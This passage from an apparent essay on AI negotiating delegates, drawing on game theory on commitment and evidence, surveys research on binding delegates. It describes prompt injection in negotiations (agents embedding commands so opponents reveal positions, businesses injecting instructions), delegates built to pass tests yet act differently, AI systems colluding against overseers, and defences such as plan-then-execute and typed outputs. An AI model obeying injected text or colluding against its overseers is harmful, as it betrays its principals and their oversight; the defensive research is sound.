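| If one sender can pass for a second, and the second for a third, the first can pass for the third | Holds |
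| A sender shows everything if hiding something would pay no better | Needed, because a high-cost supplier earns zero with or without the invoice |
| There is a tiny chance that a sender shows everything regardless, so the listener takes an unexpected document at face value | Plausible |
| Every sender ranks the possible rewards in the same way | Fails: a low-cost supplier prefers 60 to 50, while a high-cost one refuses both |
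| Whatever the listener believes, its expected payoff rises to one peak and then falls | Fails: the buyer's gain peaks at an offer of 20 and again at 70 |
| The listener's payoff changes smoothly with the reward | Fails: the buyer's gain jumps at 20 and at 70 |

Under the prior, the buyer's average gain falls from 60 to about 22.5 as the offer rises from 20 to just below 70, then jumps to 30 at an offer of 70.

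To show what can happen when senders rank rewards differently, Hart and colleagues change the example so that half the professors have bad news and the rest have no evidence. Those with bad news now want a salary close to 50, because a much higher one would bring duties they dislike. The dean can commit to paying 30 for bad news and 75 for silence. Professors with bad news prefer 30 to 75, so they reveal it. But the professors with no evidence are worth only 60, so without a commitment the dean would cut the salary for silence to 60. Those with bad news would then prefer to stay silent, and the dean would learn nothing. In another example, where one of the listener's payoffs has two peaks, commitment doubles the listener's average payoff.

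Even when these conditions fail, commitment may have no value. In Sher and Vohra's model, the two sides exchange claims, then the counterpart shows its evidence and receives a take-it-or-leave-it offer. They find that the best policy in this model needs no commitment beyond the ability to make that final offer. The same holds in the supplier example, where an updateful delegate that sees an invoice will offer 70 if the chance that the supplier is a forger is below 3/8. That chance is below 3/8 exactly when *f* is below 0.2, which is also the limit for the fixed policy.

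But an updateful delegate can't make a final offer. It still gives in to a last demand of 95, whether or not anyone has shown it an invoice. In evidence games, the listener has the last word and the sender's messages don't change anyone's payoffs, but neither has to be true in bargaining. So the updateless policy is valuable in this example because the delegate refuses demands. The policy weighs invoices no better than an updateful delegate with the last word would.

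Commitment also matters for evidence if the evidence costs something to produce. Suppose the audit costs the high-cost supplier 5. Once the supplier had paid for it, an updateful delegate would offer only 70. A supplier that foresaw this would never order the audit, and the buyer's gain would fall back to 60. If the delegate is certain to pay 75 when shown the invoice, the supplier will produce it, and the buyer gains 66.25 on average.

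A published policy can also prevent a negotiator from unintentionally ignoring messages. In a variant of the salary example, some professors have both an acceptance letter and a rejection letter. Without the two conditions that favor showing everything, one possible outcome is that the dean assumes anyone with an acceptance letter is hiding a rejection, and pays no more for it. Nobody then shows an acceptance letter, so the dean never finds out that the assumption is wrong. If the dean announced a higher salary for acceptance letters and kept to it, professors would have a reason to show them, and the dean could find out.

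Two further papers describe cases where the equivalence can fail. Silva (2020), in *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence*, argues that the standard models assume perfectly accurate evidence, and that commitment can have value when evidence is imperfect. This does not affect the forged invoice example, because a supplier knows whether it can forge an invoice, so a forger is a third kind of supplier that holds the document. Osun and Ozbay (2025), in *Evidence Games: Lying Aversion and Commitment*, ran a simple evidence game as an experiment and found that commitment did have value, which they attribute to people's dislike of lying. That dislike would give even a claim without evidence some weight. In the supplier example, though, the delegate should pay 70 on a supplier's word only if more than four in five low-cost suppliers would give up 50 rather than lie.

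### A valid argument that favors the sender

The delegate can know that a message is true and still have no reason to change its offer. Suppose the supplier proves to the delegate that the part is worth 150 to the buyer, not 100. Offering 20 now gains the buyer 97.5 on average and offering 70 gains 80, so the delegate should still offer 20. The proof changes what the part is worth to the buyer but not the prices suppliers will accept. The buyer would prefer to offer 70 to everyone only if the part were worth more than 220.

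Arguments about the supplier's own costs have a different weakness. A supplier might point out that the price of copper has risen by 30 percent, which the delegate can confirm in a minute. But a supplier that bought its copper before the rise can truthfully say the same thing. The delegate should ask for evidence that distinguishes the two cases, such as a record of what the supplier paid for its copper.

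The supplier also chose the argument, perhaps after discarding many that pointed the other way. That is a reason to hold the argument to a higher standard, though not to ignore it. Glazer and Rubinstein's listener does this by raising the threshold from 1/2 to 2/3. A policy can set the higher threshold in advance for any argument the principal anticipated. It is harder to plan for an argument that reveals a possibility the principal never considered.

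### True but selective disclosure

Suppose a supplier's costs have ten components, each of which independently had an even chance of rising or falling over the past year. The supplier sends genuine invoices for three that rose. About 95 percent of suppliers could do the same, so the delegate has learned almost nothing. If the principal had named three components in the policy beforehand, only one supplier in eight could have shown that all three had risen. The principal should therefore write down which documents the delegate will accept, rather than let the supplier choose.

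The policy also needs a response to missing documents. If the delegate knows that every supplier has a full set of accounts, it can treat silence as a sign of low costs. Suppliers with the highest costs show their accounts to get a better price. Those that remain silent then have lower costs on average, so the suppliers with the next-highest costs gain by showing theirs, and so on. Hart and colleagues trace this argument, known as unraveling, to work on disclosure from the early 1980s.

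Unraveling stops if some suppliers have no accounts to show. The professors with no evidence are worth 60 but get 50, because the dean can't tell them from those who are hiding bad news. Partial evidence loses value in the same way. In the variant with two letters, professors with only an acceptance are worth 102, and those who also have a rejection are worth 42. Both groups show only the acceptance, so the dean pays them all 90. A policy should similarly discount a true document if some of those who show it are likely to be withholding another. Hart and colleagues likewise argue that courts should be free to draw adverse inferences from a defendant's silence.

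### A threat

A low-cost supplier commits itself the way Schelling's house buyer did, by signing a contract that requires it to pay a third party 100 if it sells for less than 95. It sends the delegate a notarized copy, and the delegate is certain the contract is genuine.

If the policy is to pay 95 on seeing such a contract, every supplier will sign one, and the buyer will gain 5. If the policy is to offer 20 regardless, a supplier that knows this has no reason to sign. The invoice and the contract are equally good evidence of what they state, but the supplier's cost was fixed before anyone wrote the policy, while the supplier signed the contract because it expected a response. In the formula for the value of a policy, the cost is therefore part of *w*, the way the world is, and the contract is part of *c*, what the counterpart does when it faces the policy. Before adding a response to a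 message, the principal has to ask who could already send the message and who would make it true to get the response.

A refusal to sell is not always a threat of this kind. A supplier with a cost of 70 would turn down 60 under any policy because it would lose money. When it says so, it is only reporting its cost. A low-cost supplier can say the same thing, so the delegate should ask for the invoice. Some messages contain both a reason and a demand. If a supplier proves that its cost is 70 and insists on 95, the delegate should offer 70.

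### "I have already committed"

Anyone can send this message without proof, so if a delegate gave way to it, everyone would send it. When the message does come with proof, it usually resembles the notarized contract, and the delegate should respond in the same way.

The exception is a restriction that the supplier did not choose. Suppose one supplier in ten cannot legally sell below 95, whatever the delegate's policy is. The buyer gains nothing by refusing such a supplier and 5 by accepting. But whenever another supplier passes itself off as restricted, the buyer gains 5 instead of an average of 60, a loss of 55. Accepting benefits the buyer on average only if fewer than about one in a hundred of the other suppliers could do this. This test is far stricter than the one for the invoice because the buyer gains so little from a genuine case. The policy might reasonably make an exception for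 a statute that the delegate can look up, but it should not make one for a board resolution or a private contract, which any supplier could arrange.

An early date on the contract is weak evidence that the supplier wasn't trying to influence the delegate, because suppliers will commit before the talks if delegates excuse commitments made that early.

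## Why a counterpart would believe the policy

In every calculation so far, the supplier knows what the delegate will do. If the supplier can't see the policy, its demand depends on its guess about the policy, and the buyer can't change that guess by picking a different policy.

### When the counterpart can't see the policy

Suppose the supplier guesses that the delegate will accept any price below 100, and so demands 95. The buyer gains 5 if it has secretly told the delegate to accept that price, and nothing if it has told the delegate to refuse. The buyer therefore tells the delegate to accept, and the supplier's guess is correct.

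Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract between principal and agent can work as a commitment if the other side never sees it. He argued that hidden contracts do not change the Nash equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems of motivating an agent, and if principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party gains by changing only its own.

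A hidden policy can still work by luck. If a low-cost supplier happens to guess that the delegate refuses everything above 20, it settles for 20. The delegate never has to turn down 95, so the buyer loses nothing by instructing it to refuse, and this guess is right too. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) describes later results showing that hidden contracts can support such outcomes as long as nobody can change the contracts. But the buyer can't make the supplier expect a refusal instead of an acceptance.

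Katz also found an exception. When his conditions fail, as he thinks they typically do, contract terms that a principal wrote only to motivate an agent or share risk may commit the agent as a side effect. For instance, a supplier who knows that purchasing managers usually earn bonuses for low prices might expect a tough negotiator without seeing the contract. An AI delegate needs neither pay nor insurance, so this exception probably helps less there. The nearest equivalent may be a widely sold delegate whose default behavior suppliers already know.

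### Changing the instructions in secret

Showing the policy to the supplier isn't enough if the principal can change it afterwards. Once a supplier has demanded 95, the buyer would gain 5 by replacing the instruction to refuse. A supplier that expects this will demand 95 even if it has read the original policy.

Gerratana and Koçkesen analyze a small ultimatum game, in which one party proposes and the other responds. The responder wants to commit to rejecting a low proposal, so it signs a contract with a third party.

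| Contract | Proposal in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Visible, and nobody can change it | Generous |
| Hidden, and nobody can change it | Generous or low, depending on what the proposer expects |
| Open to change after the proposal, whether visible or hidden | Low |
| Open to change, but the third party never learns what the proposal was | Can be generous |

In the last case, the responder and the third party would both gain by cancelling the contract after a low proposal. But the third party can't tell whether the proposal was low or the responder just wants to pay it less, so it rejects the change. This protection doesn't save the commitment in the paper's other example, where two parties want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

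A principal could use the same idea by giving an outside firm a veto over changes to the delegate's policy. The firm would need to have money at stake and know nothing about the talks. Otherwise the supplier could pay the firm to approve a change, as Schelling's seller did with the bet.

### Programs that read each other

Software allows more direct observation, because one program can read another's text before acting. In a program game, each party submits a program, each program receives the text of the others, and each then outputs an action. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, applied this to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two parties get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a party that defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each party gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so without programs both defect.

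Tennenholtz's program compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. The argument that this produces cooperation has three steps.

1. If both parties submit the program, the texts match, so both cooperate and get 3.
2. If one party submits anything else, the texts differ, so the other party's program defects.
3. Against a program that defects, the party that switched gets at most 1.

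So neither party gains by switching. The parties deal only once and don't need to trust each other, but they need to know that the submitted programs are the ones that will run.

The same construction works in other games. The shared program specifies a target outcome and, for each party, a punishment that holds that party to the lowest payoff the others can force on it. Tennenholtz proved that the parties can reach any outcome in which they choose their actions independently and each gets at least this minimum.

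This result allows far more outcomes than a buyer would like. If both sides know that the part costs 20, either can guarantee itself a payoff of zero by walking away, so programs can support every price from 20 to 100. If both sides submit the same program, which trades at 25 with a copy of itself and otherwise refuses, they are in equilibrium. The same is true if the program trades at 95. The buyer gets a price of 20 in the supplier example because it fixes its policy first and the supplier reacts. Being able to read programs doesn't by itself give the buyer that advantage.

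### Which outcomes conditional commitments can support

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extended the idea from programs to any device that chooses an action in response to the other side's device. A device could be a lawyer, a contract or a newspaper advertisement. In one of the paper's examples, two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, so no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. The paper avoids this conflict by having each device respond to the other device, not to the action it produces, just as the supplier reacts to the delegate's policy.

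Their theorem covers two-party games and lets each party choose not to commit. Any outcome that gives both parties at least what they could guarantee themselves is an equilibrium for some pair of commitment devices, including outcomes that need a shared lottery. Suppose two parties want the same prize. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0, and if neither does, both get 0. When the parties randomize separately, the highest equal payoff they can expect is 3.125 each. A fair coin toss to decide who gives way would give them 5 each on average, but they may not trust each other to toss the coin.

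In the proof, each device names a lottery, a fallback action, and a number between 0 and 1. If both devices name the same lottery, the procedure adds the two numbers, drops the whole-number part, and uses the remainder to draw the outcome. As long as one party picks its number at random, the remainder is random, so the other party can't rig the draw. If the devices name different lotteries, each party takes its fallback action, which here is to fight. A party that departs from the agreed lottery therefore gets at most 2.

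These results assume that everyone knows the payoffs, but the supplier's cost is private. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) covers private information, but adds the condition that nobody gains by misreporting what they know. That limits the buyer to 60 when suppliers can only talk. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* drops this condition by letting each party make disclosure conditional as well. A supplier's program could reveal the cost only to a buyer's program that had committed to using it in a particular way. If the disclosure is verifiable, like the audited invoice, the buyer could gain 67.5 on average.

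There are many equilibria, so the parties still have to settle on one. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a real estate office full of blank contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They expect the two to choose a contract through nonbinding talk beforehand, which a deaf delegate can't take part in.

### Programs that differ, and programs half seen

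Tennenholtz's program depends on an exact match. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one party writes its program in C++ and the other in Python, the programs defect against each other. A more robust program searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Although each program's cooperation then depends on the other's, a theorem of logic by Martin Löb implies that two such programs both find the proof if the maximum length is large enough. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), different programs of this kind also cooperate with one another. Other programs simulate the opponent instead, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) finds that these support fewer outcomes than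 Tennenholtz's.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a game between a program that defects unless it can prove the other will cooperate and one that cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two must take opposite actions. The program that demands proof of cooperation never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, while the other cooperates and gets the worst payoff. A delegate's default response when it can't verify something may matter as much as its response when it can.

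Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that see only part of each other. If each party can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, the equilibria in which no party randomizes have the same outcomes as the game without programs. This finding resembles Katz's result for hidden contracts. It also applies to testing a delegate from outside, because a principal can build one that behaves well on the test messages and differently on others. In the paper's simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency led to more cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues don't treat this as good news, because the cooperating programs in their application represent AI systems colluding against their human overseers.

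### Checking one price or many branches

A policy with a response to every message is hard to check. If its responses depend on ten documents, each either present or missing, it has 1,024 branches, few of which will come up in practice. A fixed price is easy to check only if the mechanism behind it is also simple. A supplier can read ten lines of code that post a price and take no input. But a language model instructed to offer 20 whatever it hears still reads every message, so checking that it ignores them all is about as hard as checking a complicated policy.

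Doubt about one hidden branch is enough to affect the price. A low-cost supplier earns nothing at 20, so it has nothing to lose by trying a demand for 95. The buyer can remove this temptation by ending the talks after any such demand and raising its own offer slightly. If the supplier thinks the demand would succeed with probability *p*, it expects to gain 75*p* from making it, so the delegate has to offer 20 + 75*p*. A high-cost supplier with an invoice similarly needs 70 + 25*p*. With a perfectly reliable invoice, the buyer gains

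3/4 × (80 − 75*p*) + 1/4 × (30 − 25*p*) = 67.5 − 62.5*p*

This is better than the 60 from a fully believed deaf delegate whenever *p* is below 0.12. The policy doesn't need complete credibility, but listening has no benefit if the supplier sees a one-in-eight chance of finding a weak spot.

Publishing the policy reduces this doubt but lets the supplier search for weak spots for as long as it likes. Suppose the delegate judges invoices with a model that accepts 2 percent of forgeries. A supplier that gets one attempt has a 2 percent chance of success. If it has a copy of the model, it can test forgeries privately, and if each has an independent 2 percent chance, a dozen tests give it more than a 20 percent chance of finding one that works. That exceeds the limit above which the buyer should stop accepting invoices altogether. A branch that checks an auditor's digital signature is much safer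 to publish than one that relies on judgment.

A fixed offer with a short list of exceptions can keep most of the benefit. In the supplier example, the only exception is the invoice, which captures the whole gain of 7.5. Suppose instead that high costs have several causes, each with its own proof. Expensive metal affects 15 percent of all suppliers, small batches 6 percent, and two rarer causes 3 percent and 1 percent. Each exception gains the buyer 30 times the share of suppliers it covers, so exceptions for the first two causes capture 6.3 of the possible 7.5.

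The rare exceptions are also the hardest to justify. Each exception costs the buyer 50 whenever a low-cost supplier can fake the proof. With three-quarters of suppliers having low costs, an exception benefits the buyer only if the share of low-cost suppliers that can fake the proof is below 0.8 times the share of all suppliers affected by its cause. For the cause that affects 1 percent of suppliers, this means fewer than eight low-cost suppliers in a thousand. Shops already use policies like this. Kalai and colleagues mention a retailer that advertises a price of $500 but will match any competitor's price, which is a fixed offer with one exception, based on a fact that either side can check.

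The list also needs a default for every other message, such as "otherwise offer 20". The supplier can then check the list and the default by reading them instead of testing every message.

### Ways to check an AI delegate

Under one proposal, AI systems would negotiate through delegates bound to instructions that the other side can audit. Much of the recent work relies on trusted execution environments, which *AI Identity* (2026) describes as isolated areas of a processor that protect running code even from the machine's owner. Through a process called remote attestation, the hardware can also give someone elsewhere a signed, verifiable statement of which code is running.

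*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used this to prove that an agent's answers passed through a particular safety filter. The developer puts a public wrapper program containing the filter into the protected area. The hardware records a fingerprint of the wrapper before the private agent is loaded. Each answer comes with a signed document containing the fingerprint and a code computed from the question and answer. The user compares the fingerprint with the published wrapper's and never sees the agent's prompt.

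The system detected all 210 simulated attempts to alter the filter, the document or the answer. It added about 34 percent to response times, and the machine cost 19 cents an hour, about 18 times as much as a basic one. The system doesn't prove that the filter works well. One filter in the experiments caught only 54 percent of unsafe content, and Jin and colleagues warn that a malicious developer can study the public filter to get around it.

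A buyer could use a similar wrapper to block any payment above 20 without a signed invoice and any payment above 70 with one. The supplier would then need to understand only the wrapper, not the language model inside it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) takes a related approach, in which an agent must supply a machine-checkable proof that an action respects the agreed constraints before the action can run. The agent stays free to change its strategy, and nobody has to inspect or trust the rest of it. An upper limit is not enough if the supplier has to pay for an audit first. In that case, the wrapper must also guarantee a price that covers the audit.

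Small wrappers also suit the available methods of proof. According to *VET Your Agent* (2025), compact cryptographic proofs are practical for small tools and models but not yet for the billion-parameter models at the core of most agents. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) says that models running in the cloud usually lack trusted hardware. Without it, a verifier can rerun the model on recorded inputs and compare the outputs, but only after the supplier has had to decide what to demand.

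None of these methods fully prevents a secret change of instructions. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* notes that an agent in trusted hardware can still silently acquire new tools. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares an agent's model, tools and instruction fingerprint with approved versions, but in its simulation the check runs only when a request first enters the system. A fresh attestation with every offer would be better. Even then, the buyer could start a second delegate with a softer policy or have an employee phone the supplier. To rule this out, the supplier needs to know that only the wrapper can sign for the purchase, just as Schelling's seller needed to know that the board could not meet.

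### Agents that bind themselves

A wrapper binds the delegate from outside. The model inside may be ready to accept 95, but it can't make the payment. An agent that is updateless because of how it reasons would refuse without a wrapper. This leaves no third party to bribe, and it covers messages that nobody wrote a rule for. But the supplier has to believe a claim about how the agent reasons, which is much harder to show than a line of code.

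The agent's word isn't enough to convince a counterpart, since an agent that would give way gains just as much from saying that it won't. The driver in the desert could rely on the traveler's promise only because she could detect lies. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that AI negotiators could make commitments to each other based on their values, but lists false claims of principled commitment as an open problem. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that larger language models dropped promises when anyone directly told them to, so a promise from a current model is weak evidence that the model is internally committed to keeping it.

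A record of past behavior is stronger evidence, especially if it includes refusals that clearly left the agent much worse off. But an ordinary agent with a reputation to protect would refuse in those cases too. The two kinds of agent behave differently when the stakes are unusually high or no later deals are expected, and a record rarely contains many such cases. A successful policy also leaves little evidence of its most important branch, refusing 95, because suppliers who expect the delegate to refuse never ask for that much.

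Tests can fill some of this gap. If a delegate refuses in all of 300 randomly chosen trials, a supplier can be about 95 percent confident that it gives way in fewer than 1 percent of similar cases. In the earlier formula, a doubt of 1 percent costs the buyer only about 0.6. But the 1 percent bound holds only for messages like those in the trials, and a real supplier would look for the one message that makes the delegate give way. Duclaux and colleagues add that testing deters bad behavior only if the agent can't distinguish a test from a real negotiation. The supplier would also need an attestation that the model it tested is the one it now faces.

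The buyer could go further and let the supplier run an exact copy of the delegate on the demand it plans to make. The result would be direct evidence of how the delegate responds to that demand, whatever its reasoning. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites earlier work in which simulating the other party takes resources but makes cooperation possible when distrust is the only obstacle. In that work, simulation can also leave the parties worse off by making new threats possible. A supplier with its own copy could also try thousands of messages before the talks begin. The buyer could limit this by having a neutral party run the copy and allow only a few questions, but the supplier would then be less certain about everything it didn't ask.

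## Building such a delegate from a language model

The simplest way to give an AI delegate a policy is to write it into the delegate's instructions: offer 20, pay 70 to a supplier that shows an audited invoice, and refuse everything else. A language model with these instructions follows a policy in a loose sense, because it produces some response to every message. But that policy may differ from the one the principal wrote, and nobody can learn it by reading the instructions.

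### Why instructions are not a fixed policy

According to *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025), prompt injection is possible because the model receives the principal's instructions and the counterpart's message as one text and computes its reply from all of it. Developers can mark where the untrusted text begins and ends, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) reports that persistent attackers have consistently found ways around such markers.

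A supplier can exploit this by including text that the model mistakes for an instruction (prompt injection). It can also argue, as the customers in Project Vend did, until the model decides an exception is justified. Either way, the supplier writes part of the input that determines what it gets paid. The supplier responds to the policy the model actually follows, rather than the written policy whose value the principal calculated.

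### How language models hold up in negotiations

Written instructions affect how a model bargains. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had 253 people write instructions for negotiating agents, then ran about 120,000 negotiations between the agents over a chair, a lease and a job. Every agent used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the agents differed only in their instructions. Agents with more dominant instructions got better terms in the deals they closed, while agents with warmer instructions closed more deals but got less out of each one. In Project Deal, telling delegates to bargain aggressively had no significant effect, but that experiment was far smaller.

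The agent that claimed the most value did so partly by prompt injection, embedding commands in its messages that led opposing agents to reveal their bargaining positions. It then objected to any offer worse than what they had revealed. The overall winner had the model work through its goals, its price limits and the other side's likely priorities before the talks, with safeguards against revealing this analysis. It reached agreement in 81 percent of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed. This is some evidence for deciding things in advance, but it comes from a single set of instructions, and the model could still abandon its plan.

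*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a market in which agents for up to 100 customers bought from agents for up to 300 restaurants or contractors. Some businesses put false credentials, invented reviews or injected instructions into their descriptions. These had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to the business that injected instructions.

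Every model in the market also favored the first proposal it received. Agents chose that proposal 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely chose the third, so a business could win customers without any manipulation, just by answering quickly. A program that waited for three proposals and took the cheapest suitable one would remove this advantage.

Models with identical instructions can differ widely in how well they resist pressure. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,049 games among 15 agents. In each game, one agent held $100 with instructions to keep as much as possible, and another tried to raise money for a cause without using threats or deception. Which agent held the money explained 47 percent of the variance in the amount given, while which agent asked explained 2 percent. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were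 22 and 4 percent. Holders that more often refused the opening request generally lost less overall. Skill at asking was a poor predictor of how well an agent kept its own money. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the better askers but gave away 30 percent of its money as a holder.

Training changed this behavior in both directions. Qwen3-8B gave away 12 percent of its money before fine-tuning and 84 percent after fine-tuning on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant always did the persuading and almost never declined a request. Another small model went from losing 95 percent to losing 1 percent after training on transcripts from two agents that had never lost. After training, it refused every request in 98 percent of its games.

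That model is effectively a deaf delegate. Deafness works well in this game because the asker can only talk. Sadab and colleagues note that the holder's identity may matter less when the asker can supply evidence or make enforceable commitments.

Firmness can prevent an agreement when the counterpart doesn't expect it. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one agent pressed another to accept its preferred meeting time. Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini accepted that time in 47 to 62 percent of runs with persuasion and 73 to 79 percent of runs with coercion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted it in under 1 percent of runs with persuasion and 13 percent with coercion. Under persuasion, Claude offered a time acceptable to both sides in 94 percent of runs, but only 37 percent of those runs ended in the compromise, while 62 percent ended with no meeting because the other agent held out for its first choice. Holding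 out makes sense only if the other side might still give way, and Claude's messages alone could not prove that Claude wouldn't.

### Fixing the steps before reading

Settling the delegate's steps before it reads a counterpart's words is one way to stop those words from changing what it does. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes six designs that isolate an agent's actions from text it can't trust. In one, the model only picks an action from a preset list. In another, plan-then-execute, the model writes a fixed list of steps before it processes any untrusted text. That text can later supply values for the steps but can't add steps.

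*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that also fixes its plan first. A privileged model plans using only trusted information, and a separate, quarantined model reads the untrusted text.

For the buyer, the plan might be to request an invoice, extract the stated cost, check the auditor's signature, and offer 70 if the cost is 70 and the signature is valid. Otherwise the delegate offers 20. A supplier's documents can provide the cost, but they can't add a step that pays 95. The stated cost could still be false, so the buyer depends on the signature check to catch forgeries.

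This is close to an updateless policy, but the design doesn't ensure that the responses are good. For example, a model could write a plan to pay 70 to anyone who claims a cost of 70, and then carry it out without any security failure.

The main drawback is inflexibility. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that a plan written in advance can't use information that emerges later. This makes the design less suitable for long tasks such as software engineering, where an agent must keep revising its approach. Letting the agent replan would help with software, but in a negotiation it would undo the commitment. A price negotiation probably involves fewer surprises than a software project, and a default offer can cover most of them.

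### Turning messages into typed facts

Some steps require judgment, such as deciding whether a bundle of receipts adds up to a cost of 70. Jacob and colleagues let a quarantined model make such judgments, but its answer must be a whole number, a decimal, true or false, or a choice from a fixed list. None of these can carry an instruction. The designer also limits how many values the model can return, in case a long list could encode text. In the paper's shopping agent, the model that chooses the product never sees a review. It receives two numbers for each review, which rate how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is.

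In three case studies, on shopping, scheduling and bug fixing, this reduced the success rate of prompt injection to zero. However, the method isn't meant to stop input that is false but well formed, so a fake review can still lead to full marks for support, and a forged invoice to the answer "true".

*L3M* (2026) describes an even narrower channel. A quarantined reader answers one question with "yes", "no" or "unclear", and a program turns anything else, including a failure or a timeout, into "unclear". Text that takes over the reader can change only which of the three words comes out. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) also uses typed answers, but in its experiments the reader can return free text if the user approves it. In a negotiation, such an approval step would give the counterpart a way to influence the principal again.

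*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, 2025) applied the idea to conversations between agents. One filter converts each incoming message into checked fields, which removes urgency, persuasive framing and embedded instructions. Another limits how much detail the agent's own messages reveal. The tests covered 864 attacks in three domains. On GPT-5, for example, the success rate fell from 84 to 10 percent for privacy attacks and from 60 to 3 percent for security attacks. The agents completed their tasks at least as well as before.

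A buyer could combine these ideas in a delegate with three parts. A quarantined model answers the question "Do these documents show a cost of at least 70?" A short program offers 70 if the answer is "yes" and 20 otherwise. Another model can phrase the offers politely but can't change the numbers.

This limits the damage when manipulation succeeds. If a single model read the messages and set the price, a manipulative supplier might get 95. As with a hidden weak spot in a published policy, listening then beats deafness only if the chance of this is below 0.12, even when invoices are reliable. With the three-part delegate, a supplier that takes over the reader gets a "yes" at most, and therefore a price of 70. The limit is then 0.2, the same as for forged invoices. (If the reader also rejects a quarter of genuine invoices, the limit falls to 0.15.)

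A drawback of the three-part delegate is that it labels a good argument nobody anticipated "unclear" and offers 20. *Twin Agent* reports that restricted channels often make agents less useful or require designers to build a special workflow for each task. Having no channel at all can be much worse. In an example from Jacob and colleagues, a bug-fixing agent that can't read bug reports has to guess what is wrong among thousands of files. Abdelnabi's filters avoided such losses, perhaps because they used rules specific to each domain. A buyer who negotiates over the same kind of part many times could write such rules, but this would be harder for a delegate that handles one-off deals.

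### A fixed policy compared with 17 models

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) compared simple programs with language models as delegates. The benchmark contains 252 situations, such as refunds, medical bills and secondhand sales, each played against seven tactics. The counterparty is a program, so every delegate faces the same behavior. A delegate succeeds if it reaches an agreement within the principal's mandate, or walks away when none exists, without exceeding its authority or revealing confidential facts. The last column below gives the average gain in situations where an acceptable agreement exists, where 0 is a deal at the principal's limit and 1 is the best deal a faithful delegate could reach.

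| Delegate | Success | Reached agreement | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful fixed rules | 92% | 82% | 0.70 |
| The same rules, but the delegate states its limit | 0% | 60% | 0.00 |
| Never concedes | 13% | 3% | 0.02 |
| Best of 17 language models | 75% | 82% | 0.32 |

The careful rules are a policy that responds to messages. The delegate shares useful evidence, escalates when the counterparty calls an offer final, and asks the principal before accepting certain offers. These rules succeeded 92 percent of the time, more often than any model, and the weakest models succeeded only 6 percent of the time. But Liu wrote the rules knowing how the benchmark generates its situations, so 92 percent is closer to an upper limit than to what a principal should expect.

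The result for the delegate that never concedes is weaker evidence against refusing to listen than it seems. Schelling's argument for not listening applies only when the counterparty knows that the negotiator won't give in. The scripted counterparty walks away from delegates that keep asking for too much, and it can't learn in advance that this one will never concede.

Stating the limit hurt the delegate badly because the counterparty then offered exactly that amount and the delegate accepted. The buyer in the supplier example doesn't need to keep its limit secret, because the supplier already knows what the part is worth to the buyer. In Liu's tests, the models agreed to deals worse than their limit in 1 to 26 percent of episodes, but stated the limit in 2 to 80 percent.

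Current AI counterparts may exploit the other side less than Liu's program does. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) told some bargaining agents the worst price the other side would accept, and according to Liu, such agents often fail to take advantage of it.

Some of the counterparty's messages contained injected instructions to reveal identity details or accept an offer. In these episodes, the 17 models' compliance rates ranged from 5 to 57 percent. Only three models complied less than 20 percent of the time, and only one less than 12 percent, so most were above both limits for the supplier example. That one model, Gemma 4 E2B, succeeded in only 25 percent of all situations, so it would still be a poor delegate. Injected instructions raised the share of episodes with a breach of duty by 16 percentage points, while false deadlines and invented rules raised it by at most 1.

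The comparison with the supplier example is rough for several reasons. Revealing a passport number is a different mistake from accepting a forged invoice. Liu tested open models of up to 120 billion parameters, with extended reasoning switched off or set low, and leading models may do better. The injected instructions came from fixed templates, whereas a supplier with money at stake would adapt to the delegate. The limits of 0.12 and 0.2 depend on the assumptions that three suppliers in four have low costs and that every supplier who could gain from cheating tries to.

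Liu also tested one model, Qwen3.5-9B, with a code check on its binding actions. The check removed nearly all unauthorized agreements but didn't significantly raise the success rate, because it didn't inspect messages and the model kept revealing secrets. The check would probably be more useful for a buyer with a published policy, because such a buyer has less to hide. A prompting scheme from earlier work cut agreements from 59 to 26 percent and lowered the success rate by 7 points.

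### Endorsing a policy and acting on it

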